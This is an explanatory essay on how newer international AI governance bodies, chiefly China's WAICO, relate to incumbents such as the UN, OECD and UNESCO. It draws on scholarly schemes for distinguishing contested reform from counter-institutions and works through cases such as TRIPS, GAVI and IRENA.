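# Rival international institutions in AI governance: reform or counter-institution?

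## International bodies that govern AI, and the terms for comparing them

International AI governance is the work states do together, through treaties, organizations and regular meetings, to set rules for artificial intelligence and spread its benefits. Most of the early work consisted of statements of principle. States now also work through a large and untidy set of institutions. Some have few members and detailed law, while others include nearly every country but cannot bind them.

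Two events in July 2026 raised the question of how the newest of these institutions relate to the older ones. On 6 July, the United Nations opened the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026). On 16 July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year earlier.

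Observers disagree about what the second event meant for the first. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), reports that the new organization (WAICO) follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Both facts suggest that WAICO was not meant to rival the UN. Yet DENIC (2026), the registry for German internet addresses, called it a Chinese "counterweight" in *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026*, and Tanner and colleagues see in it an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The United States had already started its own coalition on chips and AI supply chains, Pax Silica, in December 2025. To judge whether such bodies add to the existing ones, press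 them to change or aim to replace them, one first has to know what the existing ones do.

### What the existing bodies do

Several of these bodies write principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 as a recommendation, which governments undertake to follow but no court enforces. A group of mostly advanced economies founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020. It asks its members to share a commitment to human rights and democratic values, cannot make rules, and now operates as part of the OECD. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is open to every state. In November 2021, all 193 of its members at the time adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which also has no means of enforcement. The United States, which was not then a member, rejoined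 in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

Binding law comes mainly from Europe. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. States outside Europe may join it, and it places duties on the governments that ratify it. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, applies in the 27 member states and to companies that sell there, wherever they are based. The Act is a regional law, but it belongs in the comparison because the European Commission's AI Office, which began enforcement on 2 August 2026, is the only institution described here that can fine a developer. The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months.

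The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and publishes a report each year, but it does not regulate AI. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

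Testing AI models is still largely national work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models under voluntary arrangements with the companies that build them. CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release. France and Germany also have institutes. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods, but the network has no authority over them or over any developer.

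Governments coordinate AI policy at summits. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, works by consensus and cannot bind its members. Its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023 and later a framework for companies to report on their practices. G7 officials updated that framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the process. The UN's Global Dialogue also coordinates policy without obliging states to act, but on a much larger scale, because every UN member state is entitled to speak. Its present mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

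AI bodies differ in membership and institutional structure as much as in function. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI bodies and instruments on both. They recorded each one's condition for entry and counted how many of five features it had: a published charter, a permanent staff, its own funding, voting rules and a clear membership list. The table gives their codes for the bodies described so far.

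| Body or instrument | Main work | Condition for entry | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Regional | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding law | Shared values | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | Principles | Capability | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Principles | Shared values | 4 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Principles | Open to all states | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Evidence, coordination | Open to all states | 3 |
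| Network of AI safety institutes | Testing | Shared values | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Coordination | Shared values | 3 |

The last column measures how complete an organization is, not its power to compel anyone. The OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention both score 4, though the first is a recommendation and the second a treaty. The codes rest on the judgment of one five-person team, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team did not formally test whether other coders would agree.

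They found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the full set of fifteen strongly emphasized development, meaning help for countries that lack AI capacity, while six of the other seven did. There is demand for that help. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written consultations before the Geneva dialogue. A new body could therefore attract members by providing help that the best-organized institutions have mostly left to others, without contradicting any of those institutions' rules.

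### Regime complexes, incumbents and parallel bodies

Political scientists call a collection of this kind a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no agreed ranking among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the competing rules on plant genetic resources. Kenya's position illustrates the idea for AI. Kenya belongs to UNESCO, was a founding member of the network of safety institutes, went to the G7's Évian summit as a partner country and, according to DENIC, signed the WAICO agreement. If those bodies gave Kenya conflicting advice on how to test a model, no higher rule would settle which to follow.

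In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a single agency for the most capable AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Guterres soon backed the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted "something less elegant", with several institutions spread over several functions. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) had already described existing governance in similar terms. Later developments are consistent with both accounts, since states have added a UN panel, a UN dialogue, WAICO and Pax Silica but still have no central agency.

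An incumbent institution is the international body that already has a mission, rules and practices on an issue when a new body appears. Whether a body is an incumbent therefore depends on the issue and the date. On AI ethics, UNESCO was clearly an incumbent when WAICO's founders signed their agreement, because its recommendation was already more than four years old. The Global Dialogue is a harder case. States promised such a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, but the General Assembly settled its terms only in August 2025, a month after China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed WAICO. The dialogue had met once when the 29 states signed the WAICO agreement, so anyone who calls WAICO a challenge to it is treating a body with a mission but hardly any practices as an incumbent.

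A parallel body is any international body whose work overlaps with an incumbent's, whatever its aim. GPAI was a parallel body when it was founded in 2020, because the OECD already did similar work, and the overlap ended in a merger. Comparing the work of WAICO and Pax Silica with that of incumbents is an easy way to tell whether they are also parallel bodies. It is much harder to tell what their founders intend toward the incumbents.

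### Compute, frontier models and open weights

Compute, one of the things these institutions would have to govern, means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to the UN panel's first report. An international agreement on compute that left out the United States would therefore miss roughly three quarters of that computing power, however many other states signed it.

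A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Models lose this status quickly; OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but is nowhere near one now. A treaty that listed models by name or set a fixed level of capability would soon regulate the wrong models.

Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Copies then spread to machines all over the world, and neither the company nor any government can recall them. If an institution checks such a model for dangers only after publication, it can warn people but cannot withdraw the model.

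### What a count of the whole field shows

There are many more bodies than the prominent ones described so far. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic map of the field in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), coding more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, they found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labor.

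Because there is no hierarchy among these institutions, none can overrule another or assign it a task. A group of states can found a new AI body without anyone's permission, and no existing body can abolish it.

The concentration of institutions in Europe is weak evidence of who has power over AI, because a count gives a small regional forum the same weight as a large organization. Compute is concentrated outside Europe.

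Weak division of labor means that many institutions do much the same work. Sorting them by function, as above, understates this overlap. The G7 has written a code of conduct as well as coordinating policy, and the UN's telecommunications agency ran a workshop on testing AI in the same week as the Geneva dialogue. If most AI institutions already overlap, then a newcomer's overlap with an incumbent is poor evidence of hostility. Showing that WAICO or Pax Silica is working against an incumbent requires further evidence, such as a rule that contradicts the incumbent's or an attempt to take over its tasks.

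The map is limited in both coverage and content. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper by Geith on the same subject, tracks institutions from 2015 to 2024. It defines a regime complex by four dimensions: scale (roughly, how many institutions there are), diversity (how much they differ in kind), density (how far they overlap) and hierarchy (whether some outrank others). The larger study also stops before the newest bodies appeared, as Guey and colleagues note. It records how institutions relate to one another but not what they stand for, so it can show that two institutions cover the same subject but not whether they agree about it. The fifteen-case comparison does try to capture values, but it uses a small sample, chosen for prominence and coded from official texts, which reflect what founders want others to believe as well as what they plan.

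### Why governments need to classify a new body

Governments have to make this judgment with incomplete evidence, because an invitation to join usually arrives before the new body has done anything. The EU is in that position now. In October 2026 the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (*Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*) relayed a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur that China had invited the European Commission to join WAICO and that the Commission had informed experts from the member states. The EU had already joined Pax Silica.

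If WAICO exists mainly to bring training and infrastructure to poorer countries, and leaves global rules to the UN, the EU would risk little by joining and would gain a say in how the organization develops. If its founders instead want it to draw authority away from bodies whose rules European states helped to write, European membership would give it some of the standing it needs to do so, and it would make sense for the EU to stay out or oppose it. No G7 or EU state was among the 29 signatories, and Western observers tend to regard the founding as a show, according to *Waico*, a commentary in the Singapore newspaper The Business Times. A government that shares that view has little reason to join or oppose WAICO, and could ignore it.

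When governments decide whether to join a new body, they consider its purpose, but also trade, their ties with the United States and China, and what the body offers them directly. A state with few data centers and few trained engineers may join for practical help and care less than the EU does about the founders' plans for the OECD.

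## How scholars classify challenges to existing institutions

When a new body overlaps with an older one, a government has to distinguish between two main possibilities, contested reform and a counter-institution. In contested reform, states pressure the older institution, sometimes by founding a parallel body, because they want to change it but keep it. A counter-institution is a body that states build to oppose, bypass or replace an existing institution's rules or authority. Scholars of international politics have developed several schemes for classifying challenges to institutions by studying subjects such as patents, vaccines, weapons and development lending, where the record is much longer than it is for AI.

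### Contested multilateralism

Morse and Keohane (2014) proposed the scheme that several of the others answer or build on. In *Contested multilateralism*, they describe how states and other actors use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. The challengers object to a particular institution but accept that countries should work together through institutions.

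A case has to meet three conditions:

1. An institution already exists on the issue, with a mission, established rules and regular practices.
2. A dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to another institution, which may be old or new. The coalition's members may or may not belong to the first institution.
3. The rules and practices of the other institution conflict with those of the first, or significantly modify them.

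These conditions exclude disagreements inside one institution, such as contradictory resolutions from the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Morse and Keohane also exclude bodies that an institution creates itself, so the UN's scientific panel on AI does not count as a challenge to the UN.

The condition about conflicting rules is hard to apply because Morse and Keohane state it in terms of rules and practices but elsewhere include missions. Some of their cases, such as the founding of the renewable energy agency IRENA, are mainly about mission. If some states founded an AI body to train engineers in poor countries and left every existing rule alone, they would not be contesting anything under the strict wording, but they might be under the broader one if they founded the body because they thought an existing institution was neglecting that work.

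### How dissatisfaction becomes a challenge

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that unhappy members of an organization can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). A believable threat to leave can make the complaint more effective. Morse and Keohane think that challengers to international institutions combine exit and voice with building an alternative. These challengers often remain members but withdraw part of their support while they build it. Some intend this to strengthen the existing institution. Morse and Keohane credit Joseph Nye with an example from the Carter administration, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which supplemented the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

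A challenge starts when a coalition fails to change an existing institution from within. If the coalition has no alternative, the institution stays as it is. If it has one, and the institution's defenders believe the coalition will use it, they would normally concede enough to keep the coalition from leaving. But the defenders may not believe the threat, since a coalition without a real alternative has every reason to pretend it has one. Even if they do believe it, a state or the institution's own staff may be able to veto the change.

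A dispute over vaccines shows how a concession can head off a challenge and how the challenge can return. In the 1980s the World Health Organization (WHO) ran one program for vaccine research and another for delivery, and neither had a mandate to help bring vaccines into commercial production. In 1990 WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the Rockefeller Foundation agreed on a Children's Vaccine Initiative to cover the whole process. WHO at first resisted the plan, then avoided an open challenge by accepting the initiative as a subordinate unit. But it favored its own programs and restricted the initiative's work with private companies. In the late 1990s critics tried to move the initiative to the World Bank, and in 1999 WHO announced it would close the initiative. The next year a coalition with strong support from the Gates Foundation set up GAVI, the Global Alliance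 for Vaccines and Immunization, outside WHO. Morse and Keohane think WHO had misjudged how serious its critics were. WHO became a partner in GAVI, but with much less authority over vaccine policy than before.

### Regime shifting and competitive regime creation

Morse and Keohane distinguish two forms of challenge. In regime shifting, a term they take from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, challengers move an issue to an existing institution whose mandate or voting rules suit them better. In competitive regime creation, they found a new institution, either a formal organization or an informal network. WHO's critics tried and failed to move the vaccine initiative to the World Bank, which would have been regime shifting. GAVI was an example of competitive regime creation. Much the same people can therefore try one form and then the other in pursuit of the same goal.

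Their clearest case of regime shifting concerns patents. In the late 1970s, American companies began to complain that developing countries gave their inventions too little protection. The obvious place to raise this was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency where each country has one vote. But in negotiations during the 1980s, developing countries asked for lower minimum standards for themselves. The United States and other rich countries then took the subject to the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that produced the World Trade Organization (WTO).

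The declaration that opened the round included a promise not to prejudice work at WIPO, and developing countries wrongly expected to talk mainly about counterfeit goods. The United States widened the agenda, partly by threatening trade sanctions. In 1994 the negotiators adopted the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards of protection for all WTO members and lets them enforce those standards through the WTO's dispute system. A country that refused it would have lost the tariff cuts in the rest of the package.

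WIPO survived, and its members soon instructed it to help countries carry out TRIPS. When trade negotiations at the WTO later stalled, WIPO regained some of its role as a place to negotiate treaties. The episode meets the conditions because an incumbent had rules, a coalition could not change them, and a second, more demanding set of rules followed.

The Proliferation Security Initiative, one of their main cases of competitive regime creation, is less clear-cut. In 2002 a Spanish warship acting on American intelligence stopped a North Korean vessel, the So San, and found missiles and warheads on board. The ship sailed on two days later because there was no lawful basis for seizing its cargo. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship generally cannot board a foreign vessel on the high seas without the consent of the country where the vessel is registered. The exceptions include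 piracy and the slave trade, but not carrying weapons technology.

American officials wanted to get around this rule without damaging the convention, which is essential to how the United States projects naval power. They could not practically amend the convention either, because the US Senate had never ratified it. In May 2003 the United States and ten partner countries announced a new, informal arrangement. Participants pledged to share information, strengthen their own laws and stop suspect shipments by lawful means. They also sought agreements with countries that register large numbers of foreign-owned ships, to make it easier to get consent to board.

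The rule about consent remained, but states changed how they worked with it. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted a resolution that treated the spread of such weapons as a threat to peace, although China had insisted on removing every mention of interdiction, the stopping of ships. By November 2012 the initiative had more than 100 participants, though not China, India, Brazil or South Africa. Morse and Keohane count it as a challenge because it altered practices at sea. That is a generous reading of "significantly modify", and one could reasonably describe the initiative as making the convention work better.

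### Contested or competitive?

A 2016 symposium in the journal *Global Constitutionalism* discussed Morse and Keohane's scheme. In *Contested or competitive multilateralism?* (2016), the legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca asked what it added to the extensive earlier work on competing regimes, the fragmentation of international law and regime complexes. She answered that Morse and Keohane had identified a conscious political decision. A regime complex may develop without anyone planning it, whereas in contested multilateralism a group of actors is unhappy with how one institution handles a problem and deliberately turns to another. She compared this with forum shopping, in which private litigants choose the court most likely to favor them.

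De Búrca's title also raises the question of whether "competitive" would be a better word than "contested". The choice matters because competing with an institution is different from contesting its rules, and either can happen without the other. A new development bank that lends on the same terms as an older one competes with it for borrowers, but its founders have not disputed any rule. Conversely, the states that signed the 1997 treaty banning landmines rejected the weak standards of an older weapons convention, but a state could belong to both, so the two did not have to compete for members. Morse and Keohane's conditions cover the treaty but not the bank, although their term for founding a new institution, "competitive regime creation", suggests that the bank should count.

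In the same symposium, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, distinguished challengers by motive, which the original scheme had mostly passed over. Some challengers object to an institution's policies. Norway, Iceland and Greenland helped found a marine mammal commission in 1992 because they opposed the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling. Others object to who holds power in an institution and what limits them. Britain promoted the European Free Trade Association in 1960 because it wanted an arrangement between governments, without the European Economic Community's authority over its members. In AI governance, a government that finds the OECD's principles too strict objects to policy, and softer principles would satisfy it. They would not satisfy a government that resents having no vote in the OECD, because its objection is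 to who holds power.

Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl also doubt Morse and Keohane's suggestion that institutions themselves lead challenges, and look instead to the states or private groups behind them. The best-known example in Morse and Keohane's article supports this point fairly well. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN's list of terrorism suspects, sued in the European courts over the freezing of his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the UN sanctions to him, because he had had no proper chance to defend himself. The Security Council had long resisted outside review of its list, but this outside pressure led it to create an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal, and in 2011 to make her recommendations difficult to overrule.

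### Established powers and rising powers

In all the cases that Morse and Keohane examine closely, most or all of the challengers come from developed countries, but the two scholars say this is not a general rule. Michael Zürn, a German political scientist, included the difference between established and rising powers in his account in *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018).

Zürn's term "counter-institutionalization" covers any practice by which actors use some international institutions to weaken or challenge others, according to Pegram's (2019) review of *A Theory of Global Governance*. The term is easily confused with "counter-institution" but is much broader. It includes states moving an issue to an existing forum to extract a reform, even though they have not created a new institution and do not want to replace an existing one.

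He traces such challenges to flaws in the international system. In Pegram's summary, international institutions gained a great deal of authority, but no higher body settles conflicts between, say, trade rules and health rules, and powerful states have built their advantages into the institutions. People and governments then question whether this authority is legitimate. The outcome depends largely on how those who hold the authority respond. Substantial reform can deepen cooperation, while symbolic gestures lead to deadlock.

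In the chapter *Counter-Institutionalization in the Global Governance System*, Zürn argues that established and rising powers have different aims. Established powers use parallel forums to keep their privileged position, especially where the main institution gives every state one vote, and he thinks this has significant downsides. Rising powers mostly want a bigger say in institutions that they regard as biased toward the West. They generally don't want to leave these institutions, but they suspect that strengthening them would only prolong Western dominance, so their behavior is often ambiguous.

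The patent case fits this account closely, since rich countries left a forum with equal votes for one where they could bargain with access to their markets. The landmine treaty fits poorly because the divide was between military powers and other states. European states and campaigners led the effort, and the United States, China and Russia opposed it. Zürn's distinction is useful mainly as a reminder that established powers challenge institutions too, not only rising powers like China. It is less helpful for understanding individual cases, because a rising power can want to replace an institution and an established power can want to reform one.

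### China's options

Ikenberry and Lim (2017), in *China’s emerging institutional statecraft*, begin with one rising state and ask what it can do. They place its options on a range:

- **Accept the rules.** China joins an institution as an ordinary member.
- **Seek more authority.** It joins and asks for a larger share of decisions, as it did over votes at the International Monetary Fund.
- **Obstruct.** It joins and blocks or narrows rules that it dislikes. China accepted the principle that states have a responsibility to protect people from atrocities, then worked in the Security Council to limit its use.
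- **Innovate outside.** It founds a new institution, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.
- **Oppose or stay away.** It rejects the existing arrangement, as with international legal rulings on the South China Sea.

A state can choose several kinds of challenge at once, even on the same issue. *China's Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance* (Wang and Sampson, 2022) describes China pressing for change inside the existing lenders while building new institutions outside them.

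Ikenberry and Lim describe three purposes that founding an institution can serve. It may give countries another place to cooperate under much the same rules. It may bring its founder influence and status, including the leverage of having an alternative to existing institutions. Or the founder may use it to challenge the prevailing rules and eventually replace them. The third purpose is closest to that of a counter-institution. An institution that serves only the first would fall outside Morse and Keohane's scheme, because its rules do not conflict with any other institution's.

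Classifying new institutions by their purpose is more informative than giving them all a single label, but it requires knowledge of motives, which are usually mixed. Ikenberry and Lim could not identify one decisive purpose even for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which they studied in detail. They also warn against treating the existing order as a single thing. China may object to the privileges of the United States, or to liberal rules on matters such as human rights, while strongly supporting state sovereignty, the basis of the whole system. A Chinese-led body that reduces American influence might therefore leave most existing rules unchanged.

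In 2017, some scholars thought it unlikely that an illiberal order would replace the liberal one, partly because the founder of any new multilateral body needs other states and has to accommodate their wishes. In 2023 they argued that a rising power's domestic system shapes the kind of power transition that follows. Stephen (2024) responded that, if they are right, there is considerable doubt that the liberal order can last as China continues to rise. A new Chinese institution would be classified the same way whether or not the liberal order lasts.

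### The schemes side by side

In *China's new multilateral institutions*, political scientist Matthew Stephen classifies parallel institutions by how they relate to the older institution once both exist. The new one may reinforce the older one, complement it, substitute for it or compete with it. The table shows how each scheme would classify a new institution whose founders stay in the old one.

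| Scheme | What it classifies | Label for the new body |
|---|---|---|
| Morse and Keohane | Method, provided that rules conflict | Competitive regime creation if its rules conflict with or significantly modify the old body's; otherwise none |
| Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl | Motive | Policy-driven or structure-driven, depending on the founders' complaint |
| Zürn | Method, and the position of the states using it | Counter-institutionalization if it weakens or challenges the old body |
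| Ikenberry and Lim | Method, then motive | External innovation, combined with one of the options for members |
| Stephen | Effect on the incumbent | Reinforcing, complementary, substitutive or competing |

Only Ikenberry and Lim's scheme would clearly classify a challenge differently if the founders of the new institution left the old one, because they would then also be opposing the old institution or staying away from it. The other schemes may not capture this change, but that matters less than it seems, because membership is poor evidence of what founders intend to do to the old institution. Rich countries remained members of WIPO while they moved its most valuable subject to the trade system. The United States wanted the law of the sea convention to survive, though it had never joined.

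The label "competitive regime creation" has a similar limit, because it covers challenges with very different outcomes. One is the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose founders wanted to keep the older convention but slightly ease the conditions for boarding ships under it. Another is UNAIDS, which took over leadership of the UN's work on AIDS from WHO. Donor governments had come to think that WHO treated the epidemic too narrowly as a medical problem, and they threatened to spend their money through bilateral programs instead. UNAIDS began work in January 1996, and many of WHO's AIDS activities, including collecting statistics, moved to it immediately. WHO later recovered part of its role.

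Morse and Keohane say that the outcome of a challenge is open, and they offer their terms as a description, not an explanation of why challenges happen or how they end. Problems arise when a government uses these terms to pass judgment on a new body. States may found a body as a bargaining move and drop it when the existing institution gives way, or they may win the concession and keep the body because by then it has staff, money and members with an interest in its survival. The two cases can look the same when the body is founded.

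Stephen's categories avoid the problem by describing effects, but effects take years to appear. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford, he described China as placing new institutions alongside established ones, "building without breaking" the existing order. This pattern across many bodies gives some reason to doubt that the next Chinese-led one is meant as a replacement.

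## Criteria that separate contested reform from a counter-institution

Scholars have not agreed on criteria for telling contested reform from a counter-institution. Most observers think China's new institutions matter for the international order, but there is "little agreement" on how, according to *China just co-created the world's biggest trade block*, an article on the political science blog The Loop. The research suggests six criteria, each based on a named work. None of these works uses all six, and how much weight each criterion deserves is a matter of judgment.

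### Rules

The most direct test, drawn from Morse and Keohane's conditions for a challenge, is whether a state can follow both bodies' rules. If the new rules cover matters the incumbent left unregulated, so that a state can easily follow both sets, they are compatible with reform. If a state can obey one body only by disobeying the other, the new one looks like a counter-institution. For example, a state could not comply with both an existing AI agreement that required developers to let foreign experts test their models before release and a new body whose members promised one another to keep foreign experts out.

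Rules that are compatible with an incumbent's can still undermine it. The 1997 landmine ban, for example, made the older weapons convention look inadequate. Contradictory rules may be a bargaining position that the new institution's founders will give up once the incumbent amends its own rules. Conflicts are also harder to detect in AI governance because so much of it consists of broad principles. Almost any new text is compatible with the principle that AI should be safe and fair, so a conflict may not appear until two bodies apply their principles to the same model.

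### What the founders want from the incumbent

Work by Ikenberry and Lim and by Wang and Sampson on China's mixed strategies suggests judging a rival institution by how its founders behave in the existing one. Governments have little reason to improve an institution they expect to discard, so founders that still pay their dues, vote and submit proposals there probably want to keep it. If they pay late, leave seats empty and stop making proposals, that suggests they are building a counter-institution.

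A state's proposals are better evidence that it wants reform than its attendance is, because a state can stay in an institution just to block its decisions. This test works only for members. China does not belong to the OECD, so its not voting there is no evidence of its intentions.

Another criterion, also based on Morse and Keohane, is whether the founders first asked the incumbent for a change and failed to get it. Van de Graaf argues in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* that governments usually try to reform an institution first, but change strategy when they come to see it as captured, meaning that certain states or interest groups control who benefits from it and it seems impervious to change. They must also be able to found a new body without the incumbent's supporters, and believe that this is the best solution. The Maldives, for example, might be unhappy with the UN climate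 convention, but they could not create a rival to it.

The best sign of reform is a demand that the incumbent institution could still meet, together with evidence that the new body would lose support if the incumbent met it. If the founders never made a demand, or ask for more each time the incumbent concedes something, they probably want the new body for its own sake. However, reformers can also become opponents after the incumbent refuses their demand, so the same history may fit either label. The effect of a concession also can't be observed until the incumbent offers one.

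Some founders have no complaint about the incumbent's policies and want a second institution as insurance. Meyer points out in *Fragmentation and Governance Risk in International Energy* that when one institution handles many issues, a state can block all of them to get its way on one. Dividing the issues among several narrow institutions spreads that risk.

### Founding text, members and resources

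One criterion is whether the founding text places a new body below the incumbent or beside it. This draws on *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes* (Henning and Pratt, 2021), which compares sets of institutions partly by the authority that some have over others. East Asian governments' regional arrangements for lending to countries in financial crisis overlapped with the work of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but deferred to its rules. Such deference suggests that the founders accept the incumbent. Founders who claim equal or final authority over a question that the incumbent already answers are closer to building a counter-institution.

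A preamble is poor evidence that a new institution defers to existing ones. Founders lose nothing by praising the UN Charter, and a promise to respect the UN doesn't imply respect for the OECD. A clause that settles which institution's rules prevail in a conflict is much better evidence, although its absence may only mean that the drafters wanted to avoid an argument.

Membership rules matter because founders can keep a new body close to their own preferences by admitting only like-minded states, as Morse and Keohane note. Excluding the incumbent's main supporters points to a counter-institution, while admitting them points to reform, since they can defend the incumbent from inside. But founders may start with a small group just because it is quicker, as with the Proliferation Security Initiative. Open membership is also ambiguous, because a founder that hopes to replace a universal organization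 needs nearly every state to join. Voting rules can help distinguish the two cases, since a body can admit everyone and still leave the important decisions to its founder.

A final criterion is whether the incumbent loses money, staff or cases, such as requests for advice or disputes to settle, once both bodies are operating. Stephen's typology in *China's new multilateral institutions* includes new institutions that substitute for older ones, and substitution should cause such losses. If the incumbent keeps its money, staff and cases or gains more of them, reform is the more likely interpretation.

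Incumbents also lose money for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as a member's budget cuts, and they sometimes hand over a task willingly. New money for a rival can hide a loss, because donors might otherwise have given it to the incumbent. The main drawback of this criterion is that resources take years to move, while governments have to decide early whether to join the rival.

### Why overlap leads to conflict in some fields and not others

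How much a new body threatens an incumbent also depends on how the institutions around them relate to one another. Henning and Pratt describe these relationships along two dimensions. Authority relations are the extent to which institutions accept one another's right to set definitive rules. Institutional differentiation is the extent to which they do different jobs, or do the same job in different regions. Unlike Raustiala and Victor, Henning and Pratt allow for regime complexes in which institutions are ranked.

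When two bodies do the same job and neither outranks the other, a government that dislikes one body's rule can follow the other's and still claim to meet international standards. The government then faces weaker consequences for breaking the first rule, and no higher authority can settle which rule applies. This makes conflict more likely, even if nobody intended it.

Division of labor reduces this danger by making the bodies poor substitutes for each other. A developer that must have its model tested cannot send its engineers on a training course instead. A ranking of the bodies limits disputes when their work does overlap. Many regional organizations send peacekeepers, as the UN does, but they depend on UN resources and generally prefer to operate under its legal authority.

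Henning and Pratt expect governments to adjust their policies most where institutions have a clear ranking and separate jobs. Large adjustments can also happen without these conditions. During the euro crisis, the IMF and European institutions overlapped without a clear ranking, yet borrowing countries changed their policies more than the theory predicts, probably because governments made the institutions work together.

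If the existing institutions all do different jobs, a dissatisfied government has nowhere to move its issue and may have little choice but to found a new institution. If several do the same job, the government can move the issue to another one. If it founds a new one anyway, it probably wants something that none of the existing institutions would give it, such as control or prestige.

### A worked example: IRENA and the International Energy Agency

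Industrialized countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the first oil shock, and only OECD members can join. The IEA had worked on renewable energy for about three decades when Germany, Denmark and Spain, all founding members of the IEA, led the creation of a separate International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Seventy-five states signed IRENA's statute in Bonn on 26 January 2009.

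Van de Graaf calls IRENA a "countervailing institution", one that states create to hedge against an existing institution. Campaigners in the three founding countries, Denmark, Germany and Spain, thought the IEA favored fossil fuels and nuclear power, and its forecasts gave them some grounds. In 1998 the IEA predicted that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, but it reached that level in 2004. In 2002 the IEA raised the forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed by the summer of 2008. The founders also had commercial interests, as seven of the ten largest wind turbine makers in 2007 were Danish, German or Spanish.

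Morse and Keohane treat the case as a clear example of competitive regime creation, but that term applies whether or not the founders wanted reform. Some of the six criteria suggest reform, while others suggest a counter-institution.

| Criterion | What happened | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | IRENA gives advice and sets no binding rules | Reform |
| Founders' conduct | The three leading states stayed in the IEA | Reform, weakly |
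| Blocked demand | Attempts to reform the IEA had failed, but the founders hardly pursued that route | Counter-institution |
| Founding text | It promises cooperation but accepts no ranking below the IEA | Unclear |
| Membership | Any UN member may join, including every IEA member | Reform |
| Resources | Much of the money was new, and the IEA's renewables staff grew | Reform |

The evidence on rules is strong. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* (2015) says the agency studies national practices "without obligations on Members' policies". Hermann Scheer, the German member of parliament who had campaigned for such an agency since 1990, wanted it to help develop standards. Roehrkasten and Westphal (2013), who interviewed almost twenty people involved in the founding, report in *IRENA and Germany's Foreign Renewable Energy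 Policy* that governments discussed and rejected this idea in 2008. IRENA could still challenge the IEA's practices, particularly its forecasts, which influence what governments and companies build.

The founders' continued membership of the IEA is weaker evidence than it looks, because the German government was divided. The ministries for the environment, development and foreign affairs, all under Social Democrats, promoted IRENA. The economics ministry, under a conservative, withheld support because it did not want to weaken the IEA, but it did not obstruct IRENA. Germany may therefore have stayed in the IEA while campaigning for IRENA because different parts of its government wanted different things.

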